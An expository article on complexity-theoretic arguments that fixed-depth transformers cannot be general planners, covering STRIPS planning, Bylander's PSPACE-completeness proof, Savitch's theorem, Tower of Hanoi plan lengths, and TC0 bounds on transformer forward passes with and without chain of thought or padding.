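# Computational complexity arguments against transformers as general planners

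## The argument and the terms it uses

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace it back to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. For most of the time since, special-purpose search programs have done the planning. More recently, researchers have given planning problems to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, with uneven results. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, acknowledge considerable progress but list faults that recur across benchmarks: the models lose track of the state of the world, propose actions that the situation does not allow, or stop before they reach the goal, especially when plans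 are long.

These language models are transformers, neural networks that process their whole input in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. One explanation of the failures puts the blame on that design. It comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory that a problem demands grow with the size of the problem, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution (the question of *plan existence*) is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.
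2. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve, in one run from its input to the next token (a *forward pass*), only problems in a far smaller class called TC0.
3. A *general planner* must answer correctly on every classical planning problem, whatever its domain and size.
4. So no transformer is a general planner.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) comes close to stating this outright. It lists AI planning among the problems that transformers of realistic numerical precision cannot solve perfectly, and it provides the theorem behind premise 2. Tom Bylander proved premise 1 in the early 1990s.

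The chain-of-thought reply concerns the scope of premise 2. A deployed language model writes a token, adds it to its input and runs again, perhaps thousands of times, so a limit on one forward pass does not by itself limit the whole sequence. Premise 2 therefore supports a conclusion only about single passes, but step 4, as worded above, is about transformers in general.

Premise 3 is a definition rather than a finding, and the reply about generality challenges it. According to this reply, no practical planner answers every planning problem correctly in a feasible time, and people certainly do not, so failing this test does not set transformers apart. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, makes a similar point about the related conjecture that P ≠ NP. He notes that, if true, it limits all classical digital computation and plausibly human brains as well, but a machine could still outdo people by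 using better, though imperfect, heuristics. "General" can also mean something weaker, such as solving most problems of the size that people actually meet, and the four steps do not rule out transformers being general in that sense.

### Classical planning through one small problem

Classical planning makes strong simplifying assumptions. The world has finitely many states, the planner knows the initial state completely, each action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. A plan is a sequence of actions that either reaches the goal or does not. The usual notation is STRIPS, named after a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 and used on Shakey, an early mobile robot. In STRIPS, a state is the set of propositions that are true in it, and any proposition not in the set is false.

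Helmert (2025), in *Automated Planning*, gives a problem from Blocksworld, the standard toy domain in planning. It has three blocks, red (R), green (G) and blue (B), described by twelve propositions. Six have the form "on(X,Y)", one for each ordered pair of blocks, three have the form "on-table(X)", and three have the form "clear(X)", meaning that nothing is on X. At the start, green is on red, and red and blue are on the table. The goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on green.

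Eighteen actions are available, each of which moves one block. The action that takes the red block from the table and puts it on the blue one consists of

- preconditions: on-table(R), clear(R), clear(B);
- an add list: on(R,B);
- a delete list: on-table(R), clear(B).

An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* only if all its preconditions hold in *s*. Carrying it out removes the propositions in the delete list and then puts in those from the add list, so that the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is valid, in the definition that Sarrof and colleagues use, if every action is applicable at the moment its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. Three actions suffice here:

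| Step | Action | Propositions true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (initial state) | on(G,R), on-table(R), on-table(B), clear(G), clear(B) |
| 1 | green from red to the table | on-table(R), on-table(G), on-table(B), clear(R), clear(G), clear(B) |
| 2 | blue from the table onto green | on(B,G), on-table(R), on-table(G), clear(R), clear(B) |
| 3 | red from the table onto blue | on(R,B), on(B,G), on-table(G), clear(R) |

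The order of moves matters even in a problem this small. A planner could start by putting the blue block on the green one, which achieves half of the goal in one move. But the red block would then be under two others, and the planner would have to undo its first move to reach it. Planning researchers call this layout the Sussman anomaly. Methods fail on it if they work through the parts of a goal one at a time and never go back.

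### Decision problems and worst-case growth

Complexity theory deals mostly with decision problems. A decision problem is an infinite collection of yes-or-no questions of one kind, and each question is an *instance* of it. In plan existence, an instance is a complete planning task, with its propositions, actions, initial state and goal. The three-block task is one instance, and its answer is yes. A program that returns a plan whenever one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none, also decides plan existence, so general planning is at least as hard as deciding plan existence.

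The size of an instance, usually written *n*, is the length of its description. In the STRIPS form above, the description lists every action separately, and the list can be long. Aiello and Georgievski mention a transport problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where loading a container onto a truck alone accounts for 45 million actions. Practical planning languages avoid such lists by using action templates, such as one "load" for all trucks. Premise 1 is about the explicit listing. Templates shorten the description without changing the problem, and Helmert and Röger (2024) point out in *Computational Complexity of Planning* that the difficulty measured against the shorter description is usually one exponential level higher.

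Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the input length *n* in the worst case. The chapter *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes* says that a problem requires *n*² steps if, for any algorithm, there is some input of length *n* on which it takes that many. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, where a fixed power of *n* bounds the number of steps, and exponential growth. At *n* = 100, *n*² is ten thousand and 2ⁿ is a number of 31 digits. The distinction is a convention, and it gives poor guidance in some contrived cases. Aaronson admits that 1.0000001ⁿ steps would be preferable to *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ for any practical input, but says that such running times are rare and that polynomial time has correlated well with efficiency in practice.

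A planning problem can have a huge number of states and still be easy, as Blocksworld shows. Three blocks allow 13 arrangements, five allow 501, and ten allow 58,941,091, while Helmert's encoding grows only from 12 propositions and 18 actions for three blocks to 110 propositions and 900 actions for ten. This makes planning look exponential, since a planner that examined every state would soon be overwhelmed. But one can always solve Blocksworld by putting all the blocks on the table and building the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. The instances that make plan existence PSPACE-complete come from other domains that STRIPS can describe, and a planner counts as general only if it can handle those too.

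A complexity result describes growth over all the instances of a problem, so it has no bearing on any single instance. A trivial program that always prints the three-step plan above solves the three-block task, and a large enough table could store the answers to any finite collection of instances. Merrill and Sabharwal accordingly warn that their limits hold for large enough inputs, and that transformers may well solve such problems when inputs are small. Premises 1 and 2 imply that every fixed transformer, answering in one pass, goes wrong on infinitely many instances. If it erred on only finitely many, one could correct them with a table and stay within TC0. The theorems do not show how long the shortest of these instances is, or whether anyone would want to solve one.

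### From TC0 to PSPACE

Five classes matter for the argument. Each contains the one above it in this table.

| Class | Limit on resources | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with majority-vote gates | sorting a list of numbers |
| L | memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length | deciding whether a path joins two points of an undirected network |
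| P | polynomial time | solving a system of linear equations |
| NP | polynomial time to check a proposed solution | deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, with no limit on time | plan existence |

In the definition of TC0, a circuit is a network of simple gates through which bits pass once, from input to output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path through them. If the depth is constant, the circuit for a longer input can have more gates working in parallel, but the chains of steps that depend on one another cannot get longer. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits are *uniform* if one small program can generate the circuit for every input length. Without this condition, someone could design each circuit separately and build in answers that no algorithm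 can find. Non-uniform TC0 therefore contains some problems that no algorithm solves, which is why Merrill and Sabharwal proved their bound for uniform TC0.

Logarithmic memory is enough for a few counters. To check whether a string of length *n* has as many 0s as 1s, a program needs to remember only two numbers no larger than *n*, which take about log *n* bits each. PSPACE allows much more memory, up to an amount polynomial in *n*. Memory can be reused, unlike time, so a PSPACE computation may run for exponentially long. A machine with 100 bits of memory, for example, can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different configurations before it has to repeat one. Problems in NP must have solutions short enough to check quickly. A plan may not qualify, because even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

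The space hierarchy theorem, a result of the 1960s, implies that polynomial memory solves problems that logarithmic memory cannot. L is therefore strictly smaller than PSPACE, and so is uniform TC0, which lies inside L. Nobody has proved that uniform TC0 differs from L, L from P, P from NP, or NP from PSPACE. At least one of the three containments from L up to PSPACE must be strict, since L and PSPACE differ, but no one knows which. Most complexity theorists believe that all three are. Even P ≠ PSPACE, which sounds much weaker than P ≠ NP, is a conjecture. It is also unproven that PSPACE contains problems outside non-uniform TC0.

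The proven gap carries over to planning because every PSPACE problem can be translated into a planning task using only logarithmic memory. PSPACE-completeness alone doesn't guarantee this. It requires that a problem lie in PSPACE and that every other PSPACE problem translate into it in polynomial time, but such a translation might need more than logarithmic memory. The translation that Helmert and Röger present turns a machine with limited memory into a planning task by writing out one action for each combination of a machine rule and a memory cell, which takes only a few counters. If plan existence were in L, all of PSPACE would therefore be in L, which contradicts the theorem. So plan existence lies outside L, and hence outside uniform TC0, without relying on any conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal's list likewise includes the assumption that TC0 differs from NP for satisfiability of logical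 formulas, but no assumption for planning.

### Forward passes, tokens and chain of thought

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the numbers at every position in two steps. The attention step brings in a weighted average of the numbers at different positions, using weights computed from the numbers themselves. In a language model, this average covers only the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward step then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network uses the numbers at the final position to choose the next token, which completes one forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, which is the intuition behind the link with constant-depth circuits.

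To produce more than one token, the model appends its choice to the text and runs again on the longer text. If *f*(*x*) is the token that the network picks for a text *x*, then Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write the text after *k* + 1 such steps as

*f*ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = *f*ᵏ(*x*) · *f*(*f*ᵏ(*x*)), with *f*⁰(*x*) = *x*,

where the dot means that the token on the right joins the end of the text on the left. Everything the model has written so far is input to its next step. Chain of thought is this same mechanism put to work before the answer: the model first writes intermediate tokens, and later passes build on them.

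Suppose we ask a model whether the three-block problem has a plan. If its next token must be "yes" or "no", it has to compute the answer in a single pass. If it may write first, it can record the state after each move, as in the rows of the Blocksworld table above, and each pass then only has to add a small step to what is already written. A model that writes out a plan with no visible reasoning falls in between, since it chooses the first action in a few passes at most but can consult its earlier actions when it chooses the tenth. As it stands, Premise 2 does not extend to cases where the model reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in their 2022 paper that a model conditioning on its own previous output violates their formal setup.

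Some researchers deliberately run the model repeatedly. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a system that runs a language model in a loop so that it doesn't have to generate a whole plan at once, and reports solutions to Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 20 disks.

How much the extra passes add depends on how many there are. With no intermediate tokens, a transformer stays within TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that with a number of tokens proportional to log *n*, it can still solve only problems in L. With polynomially many tokens, and under some idealising assumptions about attention and normalisation, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. A polynomial chain of thought therefore takes a transformer well beyond the limit in premise 2, and the argument then has to rely on the unproven claim that P ≠ PSPACE.

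## Why classical planning is PSPACE-complete

Premise 1 is a theorem with a short proof. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. One half of the proof gives a method for deciding this with polynomial memory, and the other half translates every problem in PSPACE into a planning task. The theorem concerns the problem itself, so, as Bylander remarks, it makes no difference whether a planner is linear, hierarchical, reactive or case-based.

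### Deciding with little memory

A task with *n* propositions has at most 2ⁿ states, since each proposition is either true or false, and a state takes *n* bits to write down. If a plan visits the same state twice, removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan that still reaches the goal. The shortest plan therefore never repeats a state and has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions.

A machine that can guess can check whether a plan exists one action at a time. It starts with the initial state and a step counter at zero. In each round it guesses an action, checks the preconditions, overwrites the stored state with the next one and adds one to the counter. It answers yes when the stored state satisfies the goal, and no if the guessed action is not applicable or the counter passes 2ⁿ − 1. By convention, the machine as a whole answers yes if at least one series of guesses leads to yes,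 which happens exactly when a plan exists. The machine may run for exponentially many steps, but it never has to store the actions it took. For the three-block problem, with its 12 propositions, it needs 12 bits for the state, 12 for the counter and a little working space.

Real computers cannot guess like this. They can try the alternatives one after another, but the obvious method records earlier choices so it can return to them, and that record can become exponentially long. Savitch's theorem (1970), as given in lecture notes from Georgia Tech, shows that whatever a guessing machine can do with *f*(*n*) memory, an ordinary machine can do with about *f*(*n*)², provided that *f*(*n*) is at least log *n*. The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so any problem a guessing machine can solve with polynomial memory is in PSPACE.

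The idea behind the theorem is to look for the middle of the plan instead of its next step. Bylander writes it as a procedure, Plan-Exists(*S*₁, *S*₂, *N*), that determines whether some sequence of at most *N* actions leads from state *S*₁ to state *S*₂:

- If *N* = 1, check whether the two states are the same or whether a single action leads from one to the other.
- If *N* > 1, go through all possible states *S*₃, one at a time. For each, run the procedure from *S*₁ to *S*₃ with half the number of actions, and then from *S*₃ to *S*₂ with the other half. Answer yes if both runs succeed for some *S*₃.

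The procedure saves memory because the second run can reuse the memory of the first. Starting from *N* = 2ⁿ, it reaches *N* = 1 after *n* halvings, so it has about *n* unfinished questions at any moment, each involving three *n*-bit states. Storing them takes roughly 3*n*² bits, or 432 for the three-block problem. To decide whether a plan exists, a computer runs the procedure once for each state that satisfies the goal.

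Savitch's method uses little memory but can take far more time. With 12 propositions, it may make up to 2¹⁵⁶ elementary checks (a 47-digit number) for each goal state. An ordinary search that records the states it has seen would finish after at most 4,096 states, but with n propositions its list can grow to 2ⁿ states. Savitch's method is impractical for planning, but it proves that a polynomial amount of memory suffices. No comparable method is known for time. If guessing could be removed with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps, P would equal NP.

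### Turning a computation into a planning task

The other half of the proof starts with an arbitrary problem in PSPACE, which by definition some Turing machine solves with polynomial memory. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that hold one symbol each, a head positioned at one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of internal state and symbol under the head, and determines what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next.

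A small example is a machine that accepts words with an even number of a's. It has three internal states ("even", "odd" and "yes") and erases each letter as it reads. The symbol □ stands for a blank cell.

| Internal state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Head | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | a | □ | right | odd |
| even | b | □ | right | even |
| odd | a | □ | right | even |
| odd | b | □ | right | odd |
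| even | □ | □ | stays | yes |

With a tape of three cells, the machine can handle words of two letters followed by a blank. The encoding of Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, uses three kinds of proposition. There is one for each internal state, such as state(even), one for each head position, such as head(1), and one for each pairing of a cell with a symbol, such as content(1,a). This machine needs 3 of the first kind, 4 of the second (the fourth position lies just beyond the tape, where no action applies) and 9 of the third. Each rule becomes one action per cell, which gives 15 actions. The top rule in the table, applied at cell 1, turns into

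- preconditions: state(even), head(1), content(1,a);
- add list: state(odd), head(2), content(1,□);
- delete list: state(even), head(1), content(1,a).

The goal is state(yes). For the input "aa", the planning task has this plan:

| Step | Rule and cell | Propositions true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (initial state) | state(even), head(1), content(1,a), content(2,a), content(3,□) |
| 1 | even reads a, cell 1 | state(odd), head(2), content(1,□), content(2,a), content(3,□) |
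| 2 | odd reads a, cell 2 | state(even), head(3), content(1,□), content(2,□), content(3,□) |
| 3 | even reads □, cell 3 | state(yes), head(3), content(1,□), content(2,□), content(3,□) |

The last action both deletes and adds content(3,□), because the machine writes a blank over a blank. The proposition remains true only because STRIPS applies deletions before additions, as Helmert and Röger note in their proof. With the input "ab", the machine reaches cell 3 in the state "odd", and no rule covers an odd count and a blank. No action is applicable, so the task has no plan. The task has a plan exactly when the machine accepts.

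The same construction works for any machine with polynomial memory. The machine's rules stay fixed as the input gets longer and only the tape grows, so the number of actions is the number of rules times a polynomial number of cells. If the machine needed exponentially many cells, the list of actions would be exponentially long, so the construction does not extend beyond PSPACE.

Bylander's own encoding splits each transition into three smaller actions. One packs the head position, internal state and symbol into a single proposition, one changes the symbol, and one moves the head. Each has at most two preconditions, all positive, and at most two effects, so the theorem holds even when every action is this simple. It also holds if each action has only one precondition, a case that Bylander says he had wrongly classified as NP-complete in earlier papers.

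In these encoded tasks, the planner has at most one applicable action at any moment, because the machine has at most one applicable rule. The tasks are hard because this single path can run through exponentially many states. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, had already observed that solving a similar encoding requires no backtracking, and that the proof establishes how long plans can get, not that searching for them is complicated. The worst cases behind premise 1 of the argument about transformers therefore don't require choosing among many options, only carrying out one step after another, with no known general shortcut to the end.

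A polynomial-time algorithm for plan existence would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, so none exists unless P = PSPACE. Helmert and Röger add that there is no polynomial-time translation from planning to any problem in NP unless NP = PSPACE. If NP ≠ PSPACE, one cannot in general rewrite a planning task as a logical formula of polynomial length and give it to a program that tests formulas for satisfiability.

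### Plans too long to write down

The bound of 2ⁿ − 1 actions leaves room for very long plans, and some tasks do need them. In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must all be on the remaining peg. Then the largest disk moves at least once, and the others have to be stacked on top of it again. If *T*(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, then

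*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *T*(1) = 1,

which gives *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The description of a Tower of Hanoi task grows far more slowly than its shortest plan. In a STRIPS encoding where each disk lies on a peg or directly on a larger disk, 64 disks take 2,275 propositions and 95,808 actions. The shortest plan has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, and a computer that printed a billion moves per second would need about 585 years to write it out.

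Deciding whether a plan exists for the Towers of Hanoi is trivial, since the answer is always yes. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, also use the puzzle to distinguish finding the length of the shortest plan, which takes polynomial time, from producing the plan, which takes exponential time because the plan is exponentially long. This second limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. Even if P equaled PSPACE, any system that prints a full solution for n disks would need 2ⁿ − 1 steps. PSPACE-completeness, by contrast, concerns the difficulty of determining the answer to a yes-or-no question.

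The Turing machine encoding also produces planning problems with exponentially long shortest plans. A machine that counts in binary from 000…0 to 111…1 on *m* cells, changing one cell at a time, must pass through all 2ᵐ tape contents. Its translation into a planning problem uses a number of propositions proportional to *m* and has a single shortest plan of at least 2ᵐ − 1 actions.

### If only short plans count

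Many people who ask for a plan want to carry it out, so an exponentially long plan is useless to them. If the plan's length is capped at a fixed polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*² actions, deciding whether a plan exists drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a nondeterministic machine can guess the entire plan and check it action by action in polynomial time.

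Planning with short plans is as hard as any problem in NP, because satisfiability of logical formulas can be translated into it. For each variable *x* of the formula, the task has the propositions free(*x*), true(*x*) and false(*x*). Two actions both require free(*x*) and delete it, and one adds true(*x*) while the other adds false(*x*), so the planner can set each variable only once. For a clause such as "*x* or not *y*", two actions can mark the clause as satisfied, one with the precondition true(*x*) and the other with the precondition false(*y*). The goal is to mark every clause. A plan exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and it needs no more actions than there are variables and clauses together. Bylander's version of this proof uses no deletions, because he allows preconditions that require a proposition to be false.

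The limit on plan length has to be a polynomial fixed in advance. If each task instead comes with its own limit *k*, written in binary, the problem is PSPACE-complete again. Bylander shows this, as do Helmert and Röger. Twenty binary digits can allow a million actions, so a short input can permit an exponentially long plan. Optimal planning, posed as the question of whether a plan exists within a given cost limit, is therefore in the same complexity class as deciding whether any plan exists.

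Considering only plans of polynomial length weakens the argument against transformers. The proof that plan existence lies outside uniform TC0 does not carry over to this restricted problem, so the claim that a single forward pass cannot decide it depends on the conjecture that uniform TC0 differs from NP.

Limiting plans to polynomial length can also reveal differences in complexity that don't appear in the general theorem. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) studies planning with two players, where the first acts once to make the second's goal as hard as possible to reach. Without a length limit, this problem is no harder than classical planning. With a polynomial limit, it is one level above classical planning in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes between NP and PSPACE.

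### Richer planning languages

If the input gives action templates with variables instead of listing every action, plan existence becomes EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Erol and colleagues explain that a predicate with *k* arguments over two objects has 2ᵏ instances, so a single state can be exponentially large and the number of states doubly exponential. Shortest plans can also be doubly exponential in length. Deciding whether there is a plan of at most *n* actions is therefore easier than deciding whether there is any plan, because a limit written in binary rules out plans of more than exponential length.

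No polynomial-time method decides plan existence for arbitrary templates. This result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, because the space hierarchy theorem separates EXPSPACE from PSPACE, and PSPACE contains P. A general planner has to accept any domain, so this stronger limit applies if domains are given as templates. The limit no longer applies when the templates are fixed and only the objects, initial state and goal vary. Erol and colleagues show that planning in any one such domain is in PSPACE, and that it is PSPACE-complete for some domains.

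Helmert and Röger list results for other extensions, some of which allow actions with uncertain outcomes. In this table, EXP means exponential time and 2-EXP means doubly exponential time.

| Formalism | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| classical, actions listed one by one | PSPACE-complete |
| classical, action templates in the input | EXPSPACE-complete |
| several possible outcomes, state fully visible | EXP-complete |
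| several possible outcomes, state invisible | EXPSPACE-complete |
| several possible outcomes, state partly visible | 2-EXP-complete |
| numeric variables | undecidable in most forms |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however much time and memory it has. Planning can be undecidable when the number of possible states is infinite, which function symbols allow. For example, from the constant 0 and a function "next", a planning language can form 0, next(0), next(next(0)) and so on without end. Erol and colleagues prove that plan existence is undecidable with function symbols, even if actions delete nothing and have at most one precondition each. It remains semidecidable, so a systematic search will find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none.

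Numeric variables can also make planning undecidable. A program that adds to, subtracts from and tests two counters can simulate any Turing machine, and a planning task can simulate such a program by storing the counters in numeric variables and the number of the current command in propositions. In *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) study tasks that allow only linear conditions and actions that add constants. Planning in this setting is undecidable with three numeric variables, or with two numeric variables and one proposition. They prove that it is decidable with exactly two numeric variables and no propositions.

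The best-known undecidability result in planning predates Bylander's theorem and does not apply to classical planning, though it is easy to misread as if it did. Chapman published it in a 1987 journal article, a later version of his 1985 MIT report. He had proved his planner, TWEAK, correct and complete, and he wanted to know whether a complete planner could also be guaranteed to stop. He showed that it could not, because any Turing machine with its input can be encoded as a TWEAK problem. But a Turing machine without a memory limit needs an endless tape, which Chapman described with an infinite initial state. He pointed out that this made the theorem weaker than it looked, and that planning from a finite initial state might be decidable. A second theorem of his does without the infinite initial state, but allows an action's effects to depend on the situation in which it occurs.

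In *When is Planning Decidable?*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian showed that planning is decidable when there are finitely many terms (names for objects), whether or not effects depend on the situation, and undecidable when there are infinitely many, even with ordinary STRIPS actions and a finite initial state. Many readers had attributed the undecidability in the second theorem to situation-dependent effects, but its proof also uses two counters with no upper limit, which require infinitely many names for numbers. Classical planning is decidable because it has a finite number n of propositions, so a program that works through all 2ⁿ states will always finish with the right answer.

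## What a single forward pass can compute

Premise 2 of the argument is that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass is in TC0. The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and then joins the circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys several versions of the proof.

### Turning a layer into a circuit

Suppose a transformer has *D* layers and holds *w* numbers at each input position, where *D* and *w* do not depend on the input length *n*. Suppose also that each number has *c* · log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*, an assumption known as logarithmic precision. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20. The numbers at one position then take *wc* · log₂ *n* bits, which have *n*ʷᶜ possible patterns, a polynomial number. A circuit can therefore compute any function of these bits by table look-up, with one AND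 gate to recognise each pattern and one OR gate for each output bit. The table would be impractically large for a real network, and real arithmetic needs far fewer gates, but the construction shows that constant depth and polynomial size are enough for any computation on the numbers at one position.

Table look-up takes care of most of a layer. For position *i*, the attention step computes

*a*(*i*) = Σⱼ *s*(*i*,*j*) · *v*(*j*) / Σⱼ *s*(*i*,*j*),

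where the score *s*(*i*,*j*) measures how relevant position *j* is to position *i*, and *v*(*j*) is what position *j* contributes. A circuit can do this, and the feed-forward step after it, as follows:

1. For every pair of positions, look up the score and the product *s*(*i*,*j*) · *v*(*j*). Each depends on the numbers at two positions only, and all *n*² pairs can run side by side.
2. For every position, add up its *n* products and its *n* scores.
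3. Divide one sum by the other and apply the feed-forward step. Both depend on the numbers at a single position, so look-up works again.

Only the addition uses all positions at once. Adding the numbers in pairs would take 10 rounds for 1,000 positions and 20 for a million, so the depth would grow with the input. Majority gates can add them in constant depth. Each number *m* is represented by a row of wires, the first *m* of which carry a 1, so the sum is the number of wires carrying a 1 across all *n* rows. A majority gate with enough constant inputs can test whether at least *k* wires carry a 1, and one such gate for each possible *k* gives the total. For 1,000 positions and 10-bit numbers, this takes about a million wires and a million gates.

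Each layer adds the same constant number of gate levels whatever the input length *n*, so *D* layers give a constant depth. The circuits are also uniform, because the weights are the same for every *n* and one small program can print the circuit for any length.

### Hard attention, soft attention and precision

The exact class depends on how attention distributes its weight and on how many bits the numbers have. In *unique hard attention*, a simplification that theorists use, each position copies from the single highest-scoring position. Finding that position requires no counting, since one large AND gate can check that its score is at least as high as all the others. These transformers stay inside AC0, which is defined like TC0 but without majority gates. Extra precision does not take them beyond AC0. If each layer has *H* attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel), the numbers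 at a position after *D* layers come from at most (*H* + 1)ᴰ input tokens, so they can take only polynomially many values, and a circuit can represent each value by an index. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because it provably cannot compute a majority vote.

*Average hard attention* splits the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. *Softmax* attention, the kind that language models use, gives every position a positive weight that increases exponentially with its score. Both average over many positions, so they need the addition step, and transformers that use either kind with logarithmic precision lie in uniform TC0.

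With a constant number of bits, both kinds drop to AC0. Number formats on real hardware do have a fixed size, but Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that the restriction only takes effect at lengths far beyond the usual ones. An attention head with *p*-bit numbers can give non-zero weight to at most 2^(2ᵖ) positions. By their formulas, the 16-bit format bfloat16 allows equal attention over 2¹³⁴ tokens, ordinary 16-bit numbers over about 67 million, and an 8-bit format over only about 2,048. Logarithmic precision is therefore usually the better model at the lengths people use.

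The early proofs covered only approximations with about log *n* bits, so the bound might not have applied to transformers defined with exact real numbers. Chiang's *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) closed most of this gap. For average hard attention with rational weights and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step between layers), the proof requires no rounding. The fractions get longer with each layer, but after *D* layers their length is still polynomial in *n*, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length. For softmax attention, the proof allows polynomially many bits. It also covers softmax transformers with exact real arithmetic, provided that the output differs from the threshold between yes and no by at least 2 to the power of minus some polynomial in *n*. The theorem doesn't cover a transformer with smaller margins, but no computer with polynomially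 many bits of precision could reliably distinguish its yes and no outputs. Chiang also assumes that the machine adds the *n* terms exactly and rounds only the total, and he notes that different ways of rounding can lead to different results.

| Attention | Precision | One forward pass lies in |
|---|---|---|
| unique hard | any rational numbers | AC0 |
| average hard or softmax | constant | AC0 |
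| average hard or softmax | proportional to log *n* | uniform TC0 |
| average hard, no layer normalisation | exact rational numbers | uniform TC0 |
| softmax | polynomial in *n* | uniform TC0 |

### Reaching the ceiling with padding

These results are upper bounds, and an ordinary transformer may fall short of them. One attention layer compares *n*² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have *n*³ or even *n*¹⁰ gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) close this gap in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* by adding a polynomial number of blank tokens to the input. They prove that transformers with average hard attention can then solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

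Their proof uses the fact that every problem in TC0 can be written in logic as a statement about positions in the input, built from "and", "or", "for all", "for some" and "for a majority of pairs". If the statement has *k* variables, there are *n*ᵏ ways to assign positions to them, and each assignment gets its own padding token. Each layer evaluates one more part of the statement for all assignments at once. The feed-forward step handles "and" and "or", while attention handles "for all" and "for a majority" by counting the assignments where the inner part is true. The statement is the same for all inputs, so a fixed number of layers is enough.

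Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extend the match to softmax attention. They let the weights vary with the input length *n*, as long as a program with logarithmic memory can compute them. Once precision grows like log *n*, neither extra precision nor extra width changes the complexity class. They conjecture that reasonable transformers cannot solve everything in TC0 without padding.

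One forward pass can therefore check a written plan of any length. A proposition is true before a given step if the last earlier action to change it added it, or if no earlier action changed it and it was true at the start. That last action can be identified using only statements about positions in the plan. In the three-block plan, the red block is clear before step 3 because step 1 made it clear and step 2 did not change that. A padded transformer with suitable weights can check every precondition of every step in parallel, without working through the states in order. This works because a STRIPS action has the same effects in every state where it is applicable.

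### A separation without conjectures

Most of the limits that follow from the TC0 bound are conditional. Chiang gives the example of Boolean formulas such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1). One pass can check that the brackets match, but it can evaluate all such formulas only if TC0 equals NC1, a class of somewhat deeper circuits. Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P, so the TC0 bound alone does not exclude any problem known to be in P. The limit for plan existence can be proved unconditionally because the problem is harder, and the proof has four steps.

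**Uniform TC0.** One fixed network that answers in one pass lies in uniform TC0, by the results above.

Uniform TC0 lies within L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. To evaluate a majority gate, a program evaluates the gate's inputs one at a time, each in the same way, and counts how many are true. For each level of the circuit it stores one gate number and one count, which take about log *n* bits. The number of levels is constant, so the total memory is also logarithmic. The program never stores the circuit, because uniformity lets it recompute any connection when needed.

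The space hierarchy theorem implies that L is strictly smaller than PSPACE. The proof constructs a program that takes another program's description as input, with filler to bring it to length *n*. It runs the described program on this same input, using about *n* bits of memory, and gives the opposite answer. A step counter catches runs that never end. This takes only polynomial memory, so the problem it solves is in PSPACE. If a program with logarithmic memory solved the same problem, then given its own description, with enough filler for the simulation to finish, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

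The Turing machine encoding described earlier translates any problem in PSPACE into plan existence. The translated task is too long to store in logarithmic memory, but a program can recompute each symbol as needed. Plan existence can therefore be in L only if all of PSPACE is.

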